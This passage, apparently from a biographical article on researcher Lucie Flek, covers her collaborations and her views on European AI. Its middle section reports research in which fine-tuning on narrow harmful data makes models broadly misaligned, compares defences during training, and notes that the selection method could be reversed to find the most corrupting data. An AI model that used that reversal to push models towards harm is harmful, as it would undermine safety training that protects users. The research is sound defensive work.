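The intended uses have also shifted. In 2022, Flek and her co-authors wanted to move effort from empathetic chatbots to training human carers. The University of Bonn now mentions mental health support as one situation where the profiles could guide an AI's decisions.

The 2026 paper closest to these plans is *Personality Anchoring for Social Simulation*, by Sadiri Javadi, Aksa Aksa, Fryderyk Karol Róg, Flek and Johanne Trippas. Its abstract doesn't mention LLMpathy, so it may not have come from the grant. The team had language models play film characters and public figures in 1,010 simulated conversations. Pairs of agreeable characters achieved their shared goal 62 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for pairs of disagreeable ones. The agreeable characters' more cooperative strategies explained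 only part of the difference.

Repeated simulations gave very similar results, which shows that the method is consistent but not that real people would behave the same way. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about famous characters and may exaggerate the traits they are known for, much as the readers' votes in Flekova's study of novels made almost every character a clear extravert or introvert.

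### Colleagues and collaborators

Several lab members work on other problems. Shaina Ashraf studies disinformation and led the work on *DeFaktS* (2024), a German dataset with about 20,000 labelled tweets. Ipek Baris Schlicht has worked on fact-checking and on whether chatbots can remove bias from news articles. Akbar Karimi tests how typing errors and other noise affect models, and Wei-Fan Chen works on detecting false statements in generated text. Fatimah and colleagues list Florian Mai as head of a junior research group on alignment at the lab.

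Outside the lab, Flek has worked with Ramit Sawhney on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts and with Diyi Yang on a survey about generating text for particular users, according to the publication list at b-it. Lahnala spent the summer of 2023 with a research group at Stony Brook University in New York. In 2024 she, Welch and Flek worked with H. Andrew Schwartz and others on a study of language that indicates suicide risk.

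Flek's widest collaboration concerned groups rather than individuals. She and 27 others wrote *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration* confirms her authorship. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, researchers at Copenhagen Business School and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led the work.

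The article discusses how language models affect people's ability to deliberate, decide and solve problems together. The models could make it easier to collaborate and form opinions, but they could also reduce the diversity of information people see. The authors call for openness about how companies develop the models and for monitoring of the models' effects. Flek is listed in a long alphabetical run in the middle of the author list, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

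## Alignment research and public positions on AI

A language model trained only to predict text behaves erratically and may produce harmful answers, so developers align it with what people want by training it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers then let customers fine-tune the aligned model through an online service. For example, a law firm could upload a few thousand questions with sample answers and get a version that replies in the firm's style. At the CAISA lab, Flek and her colleagues have studied how this fine-tuning can undo the alignment.

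### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow dataset can lead to broadly harmful behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views.

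Training data can cause misalignment without looking dangerous. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models became misaligned after training on numbers with sinister associations or on unpopular tastes in art. A company that inspects its customers' data could therefore miss the problem, and a customer could cause it by accident.

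Researchers have several explanations. Fine-tuning may make a model forget part of its alignment training, which would explain why even harmless data has a slight effect. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a model needs a smaller internal change to become bad at everything than to become bad at one subject. A model trained on bad legal advice could learn to give bad advice only about law, but giving bad advice about everything is the simpler rule. One possible defence is therefore to add training examples that the simpler rule would get wrong.

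### Four tests for a defence

In a study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, David Kaczér, Magnus Jørgenvåg, Clemens Vetter, Esha Afzal, Robin Haselhorst, Flek and Florian Mai compared defences that a company could apply during fine-tuning. Kaczér and Mai are the paper's contacts. The paper doesn't describe what each author did, so Flek's contribution is unclear.

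The team's four criteria were that a defence should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow task, preserve its ability to learn harmless tasks, and keep its answers coherent.

Letting the model learn the narrow task can be useful, even though the narrow tasks in the study were writing insecure code and giving bad legal, medical and security advice. Customers sometimes have good reasons to want unusual behaviour in one area. A game studio, for example, might want a character who is a terrible lawyer. Companies would be reluctant to use a defence that blocked every such request. The drawback is that a defence can pass all four tests and still leave a customer with a model that gives dangerous medical advice, because it only stops the harm from spreading to other subjects.

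### Five ways to restrain the training

The researchers tested five methods:

- **KL divergence** adds a penalty when the model's word predictions move away from those of the original model.
- **LDIFS** adds a similar penalty for changes in the model's internal activity, measured at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vectors** add a pattern of internal activity associated with "evil" behaviour during training and remove it afterwards.
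- **Inoculation prompting** tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and drops the instruction afterwards.
- **Interleaving** mixes ordinary, safe questions and answers into the customer's data.

One such penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces only the loss, *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts the customer's examples. The defence reduces *L* + λ*D* instead, where *D* is the KL divergence and λ sets how much it counts. A large λ keeps the model safe by keeping it close to the original, but this also makes the model harder to teach.

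Persona vectors and inoculation prompting both aim to prevent lasting malice by making the model more malicious during training, which seems perverse. Training on bad advice normally changes the model so that it behaves maliciously on its own. If an added vector or instruction already supplies the malice, training is less likely to build it into the model. The model should then behave normally once the researchers remove the vector or instruction.

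### Choosing the safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by interleaving safe examples that they selected rather than drew at random. To select them, they adapted a method for choosing training text that Moore and Lewis published in 2010.

They first deliberately trained several misaligned models on harmful data from subjects other than the one they wanted to defend against. To protect a model from the insecure code, for instance, they used models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. This simulates the situation of a company that has never seen its customer's dataset.

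They then took a large collection of safe questions and answers and measured how well each model predicted each answer. For an answer of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × the sum of log *P*(token | question and earlier tokens).

A high loss means that the model finds the answer unlikely. Each example gets the score

*s* = (*L*<sub>misaligned</sub> − *L*<sub>aligned</sub>) / (*L*<sub>aligned</sub> + ε),

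where *L*<sub>misaligned</sub> is the average over the misaligned models. The small constant ε prevents very high scores for answers that the aligned model happens to predict almost perfectly. Suppose the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on two examples, while the misaligned models average 1.5 on one and 1.1 on the other. Their scores are about 0.5 and 0.1. The example scoring 0.5 is more useful because a model drifting towards misalignment will predict it badly, and training will then push the model back.

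Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, since misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Adding these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers dropped answers whose first ten words included terms such as "sorry" or "cannot". They then added the best remaining examples, equal to 5 percent of the customer's data, or about 270 examples for a training set of 5,400.

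### The case of legal advice

The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on subtly harmful legal advice, then asked it eight general questions in three formats each, for a total of 24, and 30 new legal questions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives percentages of answers.

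| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Good legal advice | 0.33 | 5.54 | 0.43 |
| Bad legal advice, no defence | 25.29 | 22.67 | 22.73 |
| with KL divergence | 2.21 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| with LDIFS | 26.75 | 19.92 | 22.03 |
| with persona vectors | 1.00 | 5.67 | 3.93 |
| with inoculation prompting | 16.46 | 13.63 | 18.07 |
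| with random safe examples | 2.33 | 19.97 | 21.20 |
| with selected safe examples | 0.79 | 15.02 | 21.73 |

Training on good legal advice caused almost no misalignment, so the bad answers were responsible rather than the subject of law. With the selected safe examples, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.29 to 0.79 percent, while the model gave bad legal advice almost as often as before. Persona vectors reduced the general rate to 1.00 percent, too close to 0.79 to show which method worked better on those questions. But they also cut misaligned legal answers to 3.93 percent, which means the model had mostly failed to learn the task, although its general answers were more coherent.

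The undefended model gave misaligned answers slightly more often to general questions than to legal ones, probably because of the scoring. The bad legal advice was subtle enough that much of it may have scored above 30, and nearly a third of the legal answers were too incoherent to count.

On average across the four harmful datasets, the selected examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3 percent, while persona vectors reduced it by 96.6 percent. Random safe examples reduced it by about 87 percent, based on the paper's figures for each dataset. Most of the benefit therefore came from simply adding safe data, and careful selection removed much of the remaining misalignment.

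### Harmless tasks and larger models

Some rival methods did badly on harmless tasks. The researchers tested models on arithmetic problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got between 30 and 38 percent of these problems right. With a KL-divergence penalty, it got 0 or 1 percent, no better than before training, because the penalty held it to the usual meanings. This problem did not appear on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the score with KL divergence rose from 41.6 to 44.6 percent. The method may fail only on tasks that contradict what the model already knows.

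Persona vectors impaired learning when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to copy. On school mathematics problems, this training raised a small model's accuracy from 66 to 91 percent. When the researchers added the "evil" vector at the strength used in the other experiments, final accuracy was only 38 percent. Random safe examples did not impair learning. The researchers did not test the selected safe examples here or measure emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, so this experiment shows only which defences interfere with learning.

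The results on Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, are less favourable to the selected examples. They reduced emergent misalignment by about 87 percent on average, compared with 82 percent for random examples and 98 percent for persona vectors. Random examples did slightly better than selected ones on the legal and security datasets. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding more selected data, up to 50 percent, again reduced misalignment substantially, but this requires more training than the 5 percent they recommend as a low-overhead option.

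On the larger model, a simpler variant worked as well as the selected examples. The researchers had the original aligned model write its own answers to randomly chosen questions from the safe dataset, instead of using the dataset's answers. This reduced misalignment by about 86 percent and gave far fewer incoherent answers than the selected examples did. In the medical and security cases, the selected examples made the larger model's answers less coherent than using no defence. The paper's conclusion that careful selection works best is therefore well supported for the 7B model but doubtful for the larger one.

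Most figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods could be chance. The general test used only eight distinct questions, and an automated judge scored the answers. The team rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, a stronger model, which changed some scores but not the ranking of the methods. Both Qwen models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A company would want to repeat the tests on its own models before relying on the results.

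An attacker could also reverse the scoring method to find the examples that push a model furthest towards misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They published their code and suggested that access to the harmful training data might need restrictions.

Several of the same researchers had also tried to make beneficial use of the way fine-tuning changes a model's behavior beyond the training task. In *Survey-to-Behavior* (2025), Shangrui Nie, Mai, Kaczér, Charlie Welch, Zhixue Zhao and Flek fine-tuned models on answers to survey questions about human values. The training changed how the models answered new survey questions, judged conflicts described on Reddit and acted in text adventure games. A short questionnaire could therefore give a model particular values with little effort. The method does not settle whose values to use, and whoever writes the answers can choose harmful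 ones.

### Universities, industry and Europe

Flek's public positions are mostly about who should build and examine AI. In her hessian.AI interview, she wanted universities to scrutinise industry's models, and the ICML study shows what they can and cannot do with open ones. The team could train Qwen further and look inside the model, which a customer of a closed service cannot do, but they could not change Alibaba's original training.

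At a public event in the Deutsches Museum Bonn on 19 November 2026, an audience member asked whether Europe had already fallen behind in AI. Winter (2026) reports in *AI-Revolution* that Flek rejected the idea that Europe lacks scientific expertise. She said Europe should not restrict itself to small, specialised models, because researchers need to work on large ones to understand how they are developed. They could then apply that knowledge to specialised systems. To make this possible, she wanted European countries to plan and build computing capacity and AI models together.

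The opposing view is that Europe's best chance lies in specific applications, such as software for hospitals or factories. The cost of building leading models supports this view. According to the report discussed that evening, a leading model cost around five million dollars to develop in 2021, while a single training run now costs around 500 million and uses computing facilities worth tens of billions. Freely available models are only three to six months behind the leaders, so a European company could adapt one and spend its money on the part its customers use.

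Flek's best answer to this is that adapting existing models leaves Europe dependent on their developers. Winter notes that most open models come from China and the United States, and that anyone who builds on them inherits their developers' decisions and has to rely on future releases. If those developers stopped publishing their models, a Europe that had only adapted them would have no replacement and no one who knew how to make one.

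This is a good argument for keeping the ability to train large models, but a weaker one for trying to match the leaders. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that costs far less than 500 million dollars, though they may miss behaviour that appears only in the largest systems. Among her own institutions, the Lamarr Institute works on large multilingual models and the CAISA lab on a compact Hindi one. She has expertise in the subject, but she also stands to benefit, because shared infrastructure would bring money and computing power to researchers like her.

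### The AI100 report

The Bonn evening was about *AI Goes Mainstream*, a report that Flek co-wrote, published in November 2026. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University accepted as a programme in 2014. AI100 traces the idea to Eric Horvitz, who took part in discussions of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009 and found the questions too large for a single study. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a panel of researchers to answer the same questions.

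Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge led the 2026 panel, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, names three authors who work in Germany: Flek, her thesis supervisor Iryna Gurevych, and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The report gives the conclusions of the whole panel, so it is weaker evidence of Flek's views than what she said in Bonn.

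The panel answered 12 standing questions and drew 12 main conclusions, which Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Several concern the dangers of AI. The panel considers cybersecurity a major area for the abuse of AI, and one where powerful systems might themselves cause harm. It describes military AI, once hypothetical, as a transformative force in active conflicts. It also concludes that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence.

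On risk in general, the panel writes that dangers "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The statement covers both sides of a frequent argument between people who worry about future, more powerful systems and those who worry about present harms such as discrimination. The panel does not specify here which dangers are emerging or how likely a catastrophe is.

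A few American and Chinese organisations develop the leading AI systems, which raises the question of who will own and have access to them. Flek's call for shared European infrastructure responds to this concentration of power. AI is changing billions of lives, but the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it, and more European computing capacity would not by itself change that. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and agree on little internationally.

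The panel also warns that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and that the next five years could be just as surprising if the pace continues. According to Stanford HAI's summary of a Financial Times article of 18 November, the report's authors argue that society should see the deployment of AI as a collective choice.
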